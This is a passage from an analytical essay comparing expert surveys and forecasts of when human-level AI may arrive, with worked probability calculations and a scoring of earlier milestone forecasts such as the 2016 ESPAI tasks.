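Their absence therefore matters mainly if their opinions deserve more weight than other researchers'. They have seen systems their employers have not yet released, and they know how quickly the internal work is going. But people who expect HLMI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it, and once there, their salaries and shares depend on its success. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, encourages viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. Outsiders can't tell how much of these researchers'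 short timelines comes from inside knowledge and how much from selection.

### Other groups and their dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies. It also surveys superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers answers from April and May 2026. AGI in this survey means AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

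The condition makes these dates sound earlier than they are. If there is an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%:

$$0.8\times 0.5=0.4$$

If the other 40% were spread evenly over the second half of the century, the overall probability would reach 50% in about 2062. This treats the medians as one person's answers, which is only approximately right. The medians don't determine the ten-year probability. An even spread between 2026 and 2050 would put about 17% on the first ten years, but a panelist whose answers matched the medians could give a much lower figure if they expected progress to start slowly.

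The question also requires panelists to predict both when AGI will arrive and when they will agree that it has. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2040, but expects her colleagues to argue for five years about whether it has, should answer 2045. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the institute asks about future opinion, which it can check later by asking the panel.

A forecast of what panelists will say is easy to misreport as the probability of the scenario itself. In an earlier LEAP survey, the average expert predicted that by 2030, 23% of panelists would say that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the report first gave this as a plain probability and later restored the original wording, apparently after criticism from a commentator who writes as titotal. The two can differ greatly. If every panelist were certain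 that exactly 23% of the group would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, even though they would all give that scenario no chance of being the majority's choice.

Fifty-nine attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave much earlier dates in a February 2026 survey. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Like ESPAI, it asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a year after 2045. Among the 48 people who gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

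These answers allow a rough ten-year figure. A gamma curve that reaches 25% after four years and 50% after seven has a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 4.2 years, and it gives

$$F(10)=1-e^{-10/4.17}\left(1+\frac{10}{4.17}\right)\approx 0.69$$

The typical respondent in this group put the chance of AGI within ten years at around 70%. Seventy-three percent gave it at least a 50% chance by 2035, and probably almost everyone gave it at least 10%.

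The narrow spread of dates partly reflects who attended the summit, a group its organisers describe as self-selected. People who think AGI is many decades away have less reason to make AI safety their career and are less likely to be invited to a summit on it. Attendees also talk to one another and read the same papers, so their 59 similar answers contain less independent information than 59 answers from strangers would.

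The Cybernews poll, which ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% of them lived in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. Playtech.ro reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, a combined 66%. Another 3.9% thought it impossible. With so few respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points for the 22.3% and nine for the 66%.

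### Why the results do not fit on one scale

The groups were answering different questions, and they gave different kinds of answer.

| Group | When | What has to exist | What respondents gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI authors | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Probabilities for given years, or years for given probabilities |
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | The chance that most panelists agree it exists before 2100, and a year if they do |
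| AI-safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that can do more than 90% of 2025 roles better and more cheaply than people | Years for a 25% and a 50% chance |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | The period in which they expect it |

The 66% in the Cybernews poll is a share of respondents, not a probability. Each respondent chose a period without stating how confident they were. If all 103 had thought there was a 50% chance of AGI within four years, they would all have chosen "three to five years". A headline could then have read "100% of researchers expect AGI within five years", even though each of them thought it only slightly more likely than not.

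The poll puts loose limits on the average probability of AGI within five years, provided that people chose the period containing their own 50% date. Those who said AGI exists count as 100%, and those who chose a period within five years gave it a chance of 50% to 100%. If everyone else, apart from those who called it impossible, had a later 50% date and so gave it a chance between 0% and 50%, the average is between 44% and 81%. These limits don't hold if people instead chose the single most likely period, or the one they had read about most recently.

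The definitions differ at least as much as the answers. The Cybernews definition is clearly the easiest to meet, since it leaves out physical work and cost and requires a wide range of tasks instead of all of them. Answers can depend heavily on the definition. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, but only 5.9% said so of superintelligence, defined as AI that considerably surpasses the best human experts across many intellectual fields.

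The safety leaders' target is harder than the Cybernews one because it includes physical jobs. Several of the leaders mentioned that robots would be the limiting factor, and one would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. Their target is easier than full automation of labor (FAOL), which has almost the same wording but requires every occupation. The 50% date is 2033 for the safety leaders' target and 2098 for FAOL in the 2024 ESPAI round. The last tenth of jobs, the series of occupation questions that comes before FAOL, the 14 months between the surveys, and the difference in respondents must each account for some of the 65-year gap. Nobody can divide the gap among these causes without asking both groups the same question.

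The comparison between LEAP and ESPAI is more informative, because the usual explanations would predict an earlier date for LEAP, not a later one. LEAP's overall 50% date is around 2062, about twenty years after ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI. Yet the LEAP definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than HLMI, and the panelists answered more than a year later, after further progress in AI. The LEAP definition is stricter in one way, since it compares AI with the best tenth of professionals, and the need for most panelists to agree adds some delay, but these differences seem unlikely to account for two decades. The rest of the gap probably comes from the mix of people on the panel or from the way the institute asks the question.

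Earlier comparisons were closer. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI was within the range of other forecasts that Grace and colleagues list from around that time, some for AGI and some for AI that transforms the economy. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025. The forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043. Of two writers on the risks of advanced AI, Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 in 2022 and Holden Karnofsky gave 2060 in 2021.

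People closer to the development of frontier AI generally expect faster progress. Portfolio.hu reports that in LEAP's results, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. This pattern could arise because knowledge of the technology shortens people's timelines or because people with short timelines seek out the work.

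## Reasons researchers give for short and long timelines

Most researchers in the 2023 survey thought that progress in their area of AI had sped up during their time in it. In a 2025 survey, more than three-quarters of respondents did not believe that scaling up current methods alone would lead to AGI. The first opinion supports shorter timelines and the second longer ones, and many people probably hold both. Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, published no tally of the reasons behind their respondents' dates, so the detailed arguments for short and long timelines come mostly from named individuals, whose views may not be typical.

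### What the surveys record about the pace of progress

Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether it had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. More respondents also chose the second half in 2016 (67% against 10%) and 2022 (56% against 18%). The median respondent had spent five years in the area, so a typical respondent was comparing two consecutive periods of two or three years. The answers are evidence of a recent speed-up but provide little information about earlier decades.

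A sense that progress is accelerating doesn't necessarily lead to a short timeline, either. A larger share of respondents reported it in 2016 than in 2023, but the average probability they gave to HLMI within ten years was only about half as high in 2016.

The same block of questions produced the projection of 19 years to human-level ability mentioned earlier. If someone has worked in an area for *a* years and thinks it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance to human level in that time, a constant pace gives

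$$\text{years remaining}=\frac{a}{f}-a$$

A researcher who has worked on speech recognition for five years, and thinks the area has covered 20% of the distance in that time, would conclude that the whole distance takes 25 years at that pace and 20 remain. The result depends heavily on a fraction that nobody can measure. If she had said 10%, the answer would be 45 years, and if she had said 40%, it would be seven and a half.

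Grace and colleagues give the formula as *a*/*f*, without the subtraction. If they calculated the 19 years that way, the count starts when each respondent began working in the area instead of in 2023, and the typical remaining wait is several years shorter.

They also think the projection is too long, because it ignores the acceleration most respondents reported. Suppose the speech researcher's area moved twice as fast in the second half of her five years. It would then have covered about 6.7 percentage points in the first half and 13.3 in the second, and at the later pace the remaining 80% would take 15 years instead of 20. The projection could also be too short, since the last part of the distance may be much harder than what has been covered so far.

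### Answers on an intelligence explosion

An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability. Respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. The argument added that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within less than five years. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 said there was an "about even chance" (41% to 60%) that the argument was broadly correct. According to AI Impacts, 54% of respondents in 2022 chose that answer or a higher one, compared with 51% in 2016.

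Respondents gave lower probabilities to specific outcomes soon after HLMI. The median respondent put the chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress at 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Over the same periods, the median chances of AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions were 10% and 60%. These answers are compatible with even odds for the argument, because the argument covers a period of up to five years and concerns only what the feedback could do.

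The answers to these questions allow a rough estimate of the chance of AI far above human level within ten years. They don't show why anyone expects HLMI soon, because the questions are about the time after HLMI. The averaged 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, eight years after the survey. A tenth of that is 2%, so respondents' answers imply at least about a 2% chance of vastly superhuman AI within ten years. The figure should be somewhat higher, because HLMI might arrive before 2031 and leave more time for further progress. The estimate is rough because it multiplies an average by a median.

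### What respondents thought had driven progress

To study the causes of past progress, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade with only half as much of a given input. The inputs were researcher effort, work on training datasets, funding, better algorithms and the falling cost of computing. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have held AI back the most, but that all five inputs mattered substantially. The paper gives the estimates only in a chart, which shows that respondents disagreed widely about every input.

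Computing's first place is less informative than it looks, because the question about it described a larger change. Respondents had to imagine costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs had really fallen a hundredfold, that would mean imagining a tenfold fall, which would have left computing ten times as expensive as it was. Cutting funding in half is a much milder change. Grace and colleagues also received more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

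### Arguments for a short timeline

Many people with short timelines extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. A system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it has a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the longest horizon at 80% success as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026.

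Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The length of these tasks therefore more than tripled in a year, doubling at least every seven and a half months or so.

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 2,000 takes

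$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2000}{1.5}\right)\approx 10.4\ \text{doublings}$$

If the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, they would complete year-long projects with 80% success in about 2032. The date would be late 2029 if the doubling time fell to four months, and 2038 if it rose to fourteen. Someone who trusts the extrapolation can therefore expect very capable AI within ten years even if progress slows a good deal.

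Forecasters expect growth in the 80% horizon to slow. In the institute's survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave even odds of that happening by 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model only towards the end of the survey period, so many respondents probably didn't take it into account.

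It is also unclear what a long horizon on METR's benchmark would mean for other work. Its tasks are software tasks, and a benchmark task needs instructions that a system can follow alone and a result that someone can score, but a year of real work includes deciding what to do next and noticing that the original plan was wrong. A benchmark also can't measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks, so the data become unreliable as systems approach the lengths that matter most for HLMI.

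People seem to differ more over this uncertainty than over what they expect in the next few months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well at predicting AI progress in 2025. It contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median AGI date was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Both could accept the same benchmark results and still disagree about whether wider effects will follow.

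#### AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers who doubt that current progress is fast enough to reach HLMI within ten years may still expect AI to speed it up. On this view, AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which will let laboratories improve their systems faster, and the better systems will then do even more of the research. HLMI could then arrive much sooner than past progress alone would suggest.

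There is good evidence that AI is doing more of the work of developing AI. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reports Anthropic's figures for work inside the company. The share of approved code that AI wrote rose from under 10% in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did itself, with people only supervising, rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and it sells the system it measured.

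The same article covers a joint paper by 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They think that within two years AI could carry out most of the complex AI research projects that now take people months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, and that a runaway loop could start with AI speeding up research. All of these people chose to speak or sign, so their views don't show how common the opinion is.

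A large share of the work does not mean an equally large gain in speed. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of the time that a project needs and does that part instantly, while people do the rest as slowly as before. The project then runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If *f* is 26%, the factor is only 1.35. To make research ten times as fast, as in the survey's argument for an intelligence explosion, AI would have to take over work that fills 90% of the time. For the same reason, the share of code that AI writes, 80%, is a weak guide to speed. If programming takes up a third of a project and AI makes 80% of the programming instant, the project runs about 1.36 times as fast.

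This calculation assumes the laboratory carries out the same projects as before. If research labour becomes cheap, the laboratory can start many more, and total progress could rise by more than the formula gives. But experiments need computing power, which extra AI researchers would have to share. Respondents in the 2023 survey thought several inputs had contributed substantially to past progress, which is a reason to doubt that a tenfold increase in one of them would produce a tenfold increase in progress.

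The survey also supports this argument only in part. The feedback can bring HLMI closer only if AI takes over AI research before it can do everything else. Respondents expected AI to manage the narrower task of writing a machine-learning paper before HLMI, but to take over the occupation of AI researcher after it.

Opinion may have changed since then. According to Playtech.ro, 26.2% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 said that AI that can speed up its own research and development already existed, and 21.4% expected it within two years. Another 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen. The poll described systems that help to build better versions of themselves with reduced human involvement, which is a much weaker condition than AI doing nearly all of the research.

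#### More computing power and more money

A simpler argument is that AI systems should keep improving because more computing power has made them more capable and companies are buying far more of it. Bengio and colleagues support the claim about past improvement, finding that developers still get better results from larger models and more initial training. Developers have also made large gains by letting models use more computing power while answering. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

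Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030 despite heavy investment, for example because of shortages of data or energy. They consider it equally plausible that progress will continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The investments show what the companies' leaders believe, but an AFP report in Fortune (2025) points out that predictions of early AGI also help to justify the spending.

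Spending also can't keep growing at a high rate for long. If it stood at $500 billion a year and doubled annually, it would pass $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, in less than eight years. Growth has to slow well before then. If more computing power is what AI needs to reach human level, it is most likely to get there during the years of fastest growth, which fall within the next decade. Someone who holds this view could give HLMI a high chance of arriving by the early 2030s and a lower chance in each later year. Their forecast would then have a high ten-year probability but a distant 50% date.

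### Arguments for a long timeline

Many of the tasks HLMI covers are physical. An AI system that equals the best programmers and scientists still doesn't qualify if a robot can't wire a house more cheaply than an electrician. In the 2023 questionnaire, the task is to wire a new home, given a one-sentence instruction and the information a human would receive. The robot must find its way around the house, handle stiff cable in tight spaces and avoid dangerous mistakes. Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems still reason badly about physical space.

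A supporter of short timelines can reply that better AI would also speed up robotics. HLMI also doesn't require millions of robots, since the definition excludes adoption.

The 2023 answers give little sign that respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle. The averaged forecasts gave 33 of the 39 narrow tasks at least an even chance within ten years, including folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, assembling any LEGO set and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Of the six tasks with later dates, only wiring a house is physical. The other five involve mathematics, machine-learning research or working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Construction and repair are also not among the five categories of occupation that respondents most often named as among the last to become automatable, although some work in those categories, such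 as surgery and laboratory work, needs skilled hands.

Respondents may have changed their minds since 2023, because AI has become much better at programming and mathematics. The AI-safety leaders who named robots as the limiting factor answered in February 2026. As AI improves at intellectual tasks, a larger share of the remaining tasks is physical.

Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, says that many people have moved their forecasts later as they realised how uneven AI's performance is, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He adds that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay a complete transformation of society. Uneven performance is a good reason to expect HLMI later, and a stronger one than inertia, which mostly affects how soon AI is adopted rather than when HLMI becomes feasible.

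#### Success half the time is not reliability

Employers need work that is right nearly every time, and a system that completes a task half the time falls far short of that. A simple model shows how large the gap could be. Assume that a system has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of a task. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks that take an expert 1.5 hours, its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is

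$$0.8^{\,t/1.5}$$

The system would then succeed half the time on 4.7-hour tasks, 30% of the time on eight-hour tasks and 0.3% of the time on forty-hour tasks. It would reach 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. A headline figure based on 50% success would therefore make the system look about seventy times as capable as one based on 99%.

The model underestimates systems that notice and repair their own mistakes. But Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, so the model is a reasonable first approximation for now.

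The objection to this argument is that reliability improves too. If the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months, systems will succeed 99% of the time on tasks of a given length about three and a half years after they succeed half the time, because the seventyfold gap between the two horizons is about six doublings. On those assumptions, unreliability delays HLMI by a few years, and it supports a much later date only if growth slows or the last failures are unusually hard to remove. People also make mistakes, and HLMI only requires machines to do better than human workers.

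#### The need for new ideas

The strongest survey evidence for long timelines concerns whether current methods are enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people alongside the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. More than three-quarters of respondents believed that scaling up current methods alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Sixty percent thought that human-like thinking would need methods that are at least half symbolic. Symbolic methods use explicit rules and logical structures, while today's leading systems learn their behaviour from data.

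According to The Decoder, the panel said that current systems plan poorly over long periods, can't learn continuously, lack a human-like memory of past events and have a weak grasp of cause and effect. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who works at IBM and led the panel as AAAI president, said that AI still struggles with basic reasoning.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in February 2025 that scaling up large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, would not produce human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was less categorical in January 2026, saying that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026). He listed learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning as possible areas. He sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as having every human cognitive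 ability, up to the highest levels of scientific and artistic creativity.

The AAAI result is weaker evidence about timing than it seems. It measures how many respondents hold an opinion, and someone could hold that opinion while giving current methods a 20% chance of reaching AGI. The word "alone" also matters, because a respondent in early 2025 might have thought of scaling as training ever larger models on more text. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. The respondent could be right that scaling alone would fail, and AGI could still come within ten years from the methods developers were already adding.

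Cybernews asked 103 researchers a more direct question in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods were enough and 26.2% said that they might be. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The AAAI survey asked a different question, and Cybernews had a small sample and a definition of AGI that is easy to meet, so the 52.4% does not show that opinion has softened since the AAAI survey.

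The poll shows that people can expect AGI soon and still think it needs a breakthrough. Sixty-six percent said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% said a breakthrough was needed, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough to come soon.

How much the need for new ideas lowers a ten-year probability depends on how many the field needs and how often it finds them. Suppose necessary breakthroughs come at random, with an average of λ in ten years. The chance of at least one within ten years is 1 − *e*^(−λ), and the chance of at least two is

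$$1-e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

If the ideas come once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one within ten years is 63%, and the chance of at least two is 26%. If they come once every twenty years, the chances fall to 39% and 9%. These figures cover only the discovery of the ideas, which researchers would still need time to turn into working systems. A researcher who agrees with Hassabis could reasonably arrive at a ten-year probability well above 10% or somewhat below it.

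### Why a sceptic may still give ten percent

A person who finds the case for a long timeline stronger does not have to give the next ten years a negligible chance. She has to allow for the possibility that she is wrong. If *w* is her confidence in the long-timeline case, her ten-year probability is

$$p=w\,p_{\text{long}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{short}}$$

where *p*-long and *p*-short are the probabilities she would give if each case were correct. Suppose she is 75% confident that AI needs ideas that nobody has yet. If so, she gives HLMI a 3% chance within ten years. If current methods are in fact enough, she gives it 40%. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 12%. Although she rejects the short-timeline case at odds of three to one, it supplies most of her probability. With the same two estimates, she would have to be more than 81% confident in the long-timeline case to go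 below 10%.

A sceptic could give a lower probability, because HLMI requires overcoming every obstacle. Suppose she gives each of three developments a 50% chance within ten years: cheap and skilful robots, reliable performance on long tasks, and the discovery of the missing ideas. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. At 40% each, it is 6.4%.

The obstacles are probably not independent, though. A method that let machines learn continuously from experience would probably also make them more reliable and help robots cope with unfamiliar houses. Solving one problem would then make solving the others more likely, so the combined probability would be higher than the product of the individual probabilities, up to 40% in the extreme case where solving one meant solving them all. Two researchers can therefore agree about how hard each problem is while one gives an estimate above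 10% and the other below it, because the first thinks a single advance could solve several problems.

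## How earlier forecasts have held up

Two of the ten-year periods that researchers were asked about have ended, and HLMI arrived in neither. Forecasts of around 10% made that the likely outcome, so it is only weak evidence of their accuracy. The surveys' forecasts of narrower milestones are a better test. By early 2023, AI had reached about as many of these milestones as researchers predicted in 2016, but often not the ones they predicted. Language and programming had advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

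### Ten-year periods that have ended

Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, so their ten years ended in 2022 and 2023. For the first ESPAI respondents, the period ended in the summer of 2026. The typical ten-year probability was about 10% in the earlier survey, and the average was about 11% in the later one. (Some researchers say that AGI already exists, but they are using a much weaker definition than ESPAI's HLMI.)

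Someone who gives HLMI a probability *p* gives its absence a probability of 1 − *p*. When HLMI fails to arrive, the evidence favours forecaster A over forecaster B by a factor of

$$\frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B}$$

If A gave HLMI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and B gave it 11%, its failure to arrive favours A by a factor of 0.99/0.89, or about 1.1. A reader who trusted them equally in 2016 should now favour A by about 53 to 47. The same outcome favours B over someone who said 50% by a factor of 0.89/0.50, or about 1.8. It counts heavily only against people who were nearly certain HLMI would arrive, favouring B over someone who said 90% by a factor of about nine.

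Low probabilities are hard to check because the most likely outcome is that the event doesn't happen, and that is only slightly more likely under a 1% forecast than under an 11% one. If HLMI had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the 11% forecast by a factor of eleven. To favour the 1% forecast by twenty to one, about 28 independent events with those same two forecasts would all have to fail to happen. The surveys provide only two periods, which overlap by about six years and concern almost the same event.

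### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In 2016, ESPAI respondents also forecast when 32 narrower tasks, such as winning at poker and folding laundry, would be feasible for AI. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers of the respondents who gave dates. A task counted as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could build a system for it in under a year, but outsiders can only see what laboratories have done. He therefore took the probability respondents gave that each task would be feasible by early 2022, five and a half years after the survey, and checked whether anyone had publicly achieved it a year later, by February 2023.

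He estimated that the forecasts implied about nine successes, and he counted ten. Because some verdicts were judgement calls, he gave a 90% range of seven to fifteen. Readers can also use his table to group the results by how likely researchers had thought each task was.

| Researchers' probability for early 2022 | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
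| 50% or more | 8 | 4 |

The total was almost right partly because errors cancelled out. The four failures in the last row were three games and folding laundry. The six successes in the middle row included transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than researchers predicted in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

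He summarised their accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *o*ᵢ is 1 if task *i* happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. A perfect forecaster would get 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29). This suggests that their forecasts had no strong overall bias toward too early or too late.

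But 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.215 that someone would have scored by giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that in fact happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the researchers' views on which tasks would come first improved the score very little.

Levermore thinks the researchers had some ability to pick the right areas, because randomly reassigning their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But he tried only one random assignment. The average over all possible assignments, calculated from his rounded probabilities, is about 0.27, so the researchers beat chance by less than his comparison suggests.

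He also points out that his method rounds most probabilities down, which makes the researchers look less precise than they were, and that laboratories may have reached milestones without announcing them.

The result might also have been different for the respondents who gave probabilities instead of dates. Those who gave dates thought AI had an even chance of composing a top-forty song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. Levermore compared the two groups on ten tasks and found that the second group's forecasts were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. He couldn't score that group in 2023, because the nearest date in their questions was ten years away.

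That date has passed, and so have the median 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks. Together, the median answers of the respondents who gave dates imply that roughly 18 tasks would be feasible by summer 2026. Checking that number would be a much stronger test than the one in 2023, when the 50% dates had passed for only nine tasks.

### Eight tasks

Individual tasks show more clearly where the forecasts went wrong and how much the results depend on the wording. For six of the tasks in the table below, the outcome is based on Levermore's verdicts. For the other two, it is based on later achievements that closely resemble the milestone but don't match it exactly.

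One of these is the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students in North America. Levermore marked it as not achieved by February 2023, and the closest evidence since comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. In 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). An informal forum post, *Hurtling through 2026*, says several AI systems got a perfect score in July 2026.

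The other task is fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further to make it better at something. This task was new in the 2023 survey, and Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do it by 2028. For most other tasks, they show the 2022 and 2023 forecast dates only as points on a chart.

| Task | Round | 50% date | Outcome | Source |
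|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2019 | Achieved by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2016 | 2020 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players in at least half of games, seeing only the screen | 2016 | 2021 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Levermore |
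| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism checks | 2016 | 2023 | Disputed, but probably achieved in 2023 | Levermore |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms from a specification and examples | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved by February 2023 | Levermore |
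| Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam contest | 2016 | 2051 | Probably achieved by 2026 | Epoch AI; *Hurtling through 2026* |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model, given a one-sentence description and no further help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Probably achieved in 2025 | Epoch AI |

The forecast for the Putnam math competition was the furthest off. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching this milestone within 35 years. The combined forecast in 2023 shortened that to within ten years, and AI systems may have taken only three.

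The milestone requires AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, which draws on university mathematics, so a perfect IMO score isn't enough to show that AI has met it. Epoch AI also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the 2025 medals, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The perfect scores in 2026 largely resolve that concern. A laboratory whose system can get a perfect IMO score could probably build one that meets the Putnam milestone within a year, which is enough for the milestone to count as "feasible".

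The evidence on fine-tuning comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning the older model GPT-2. A score of 0 matches the code a system starts with, and 1 matches the human experts' result. Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 in 2025, but this is an average over five of the seven problems, so it doesn't isolate fine-tuning. RE-Bench also provides starting code, while the milestone provides only a one-sentence description of the task. However, the milestone requires only some improvement on a benchmark chosen in advance.

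The history essay caused a dispute about what counts as a high grade. Levermore judged that no model publicly available by February 2023 had achieved the task. A reader graded a GPT-3.5 essay in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's post, and found it not quite good enough. Levermore replied that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, though he had not looked into it in depth. If he is right, the forecast date of 2023 was almost exactly correct.

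The failures in games are harder to interpret. A game can remain unbeaten because the problem is hard or because no well-funded laboratory has tried it, and only the first reason makes the forecast wrong. Few laboratories had a commercial reason to perfect a system for Angry Birds. Laundry is a better example of a forecast that was too early, because a robot that folded clothes as quickly as a shop employee would be worth a lot of money. However, Levermore's verdicts stop in February 2023, so they show that AI had not done these tasks by the forecast dates, but not how far off those dates were.

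### Why most task dates moved later

When Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the 2016 tasks with the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, 15 had moved later and three earlier. If each date had been equally likely to move either way, a split of 15 or more in the later direction would have a probability of

$$\frac{816+153+18+1}{2^{18}}\approx 0.4\%$$

This looks like evidence that researchers were too optimistic in 2016 and then kept moving their predicted dates later. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't expect all her revisions to go in the same direction, because if she did, she should already have changed her forecast.

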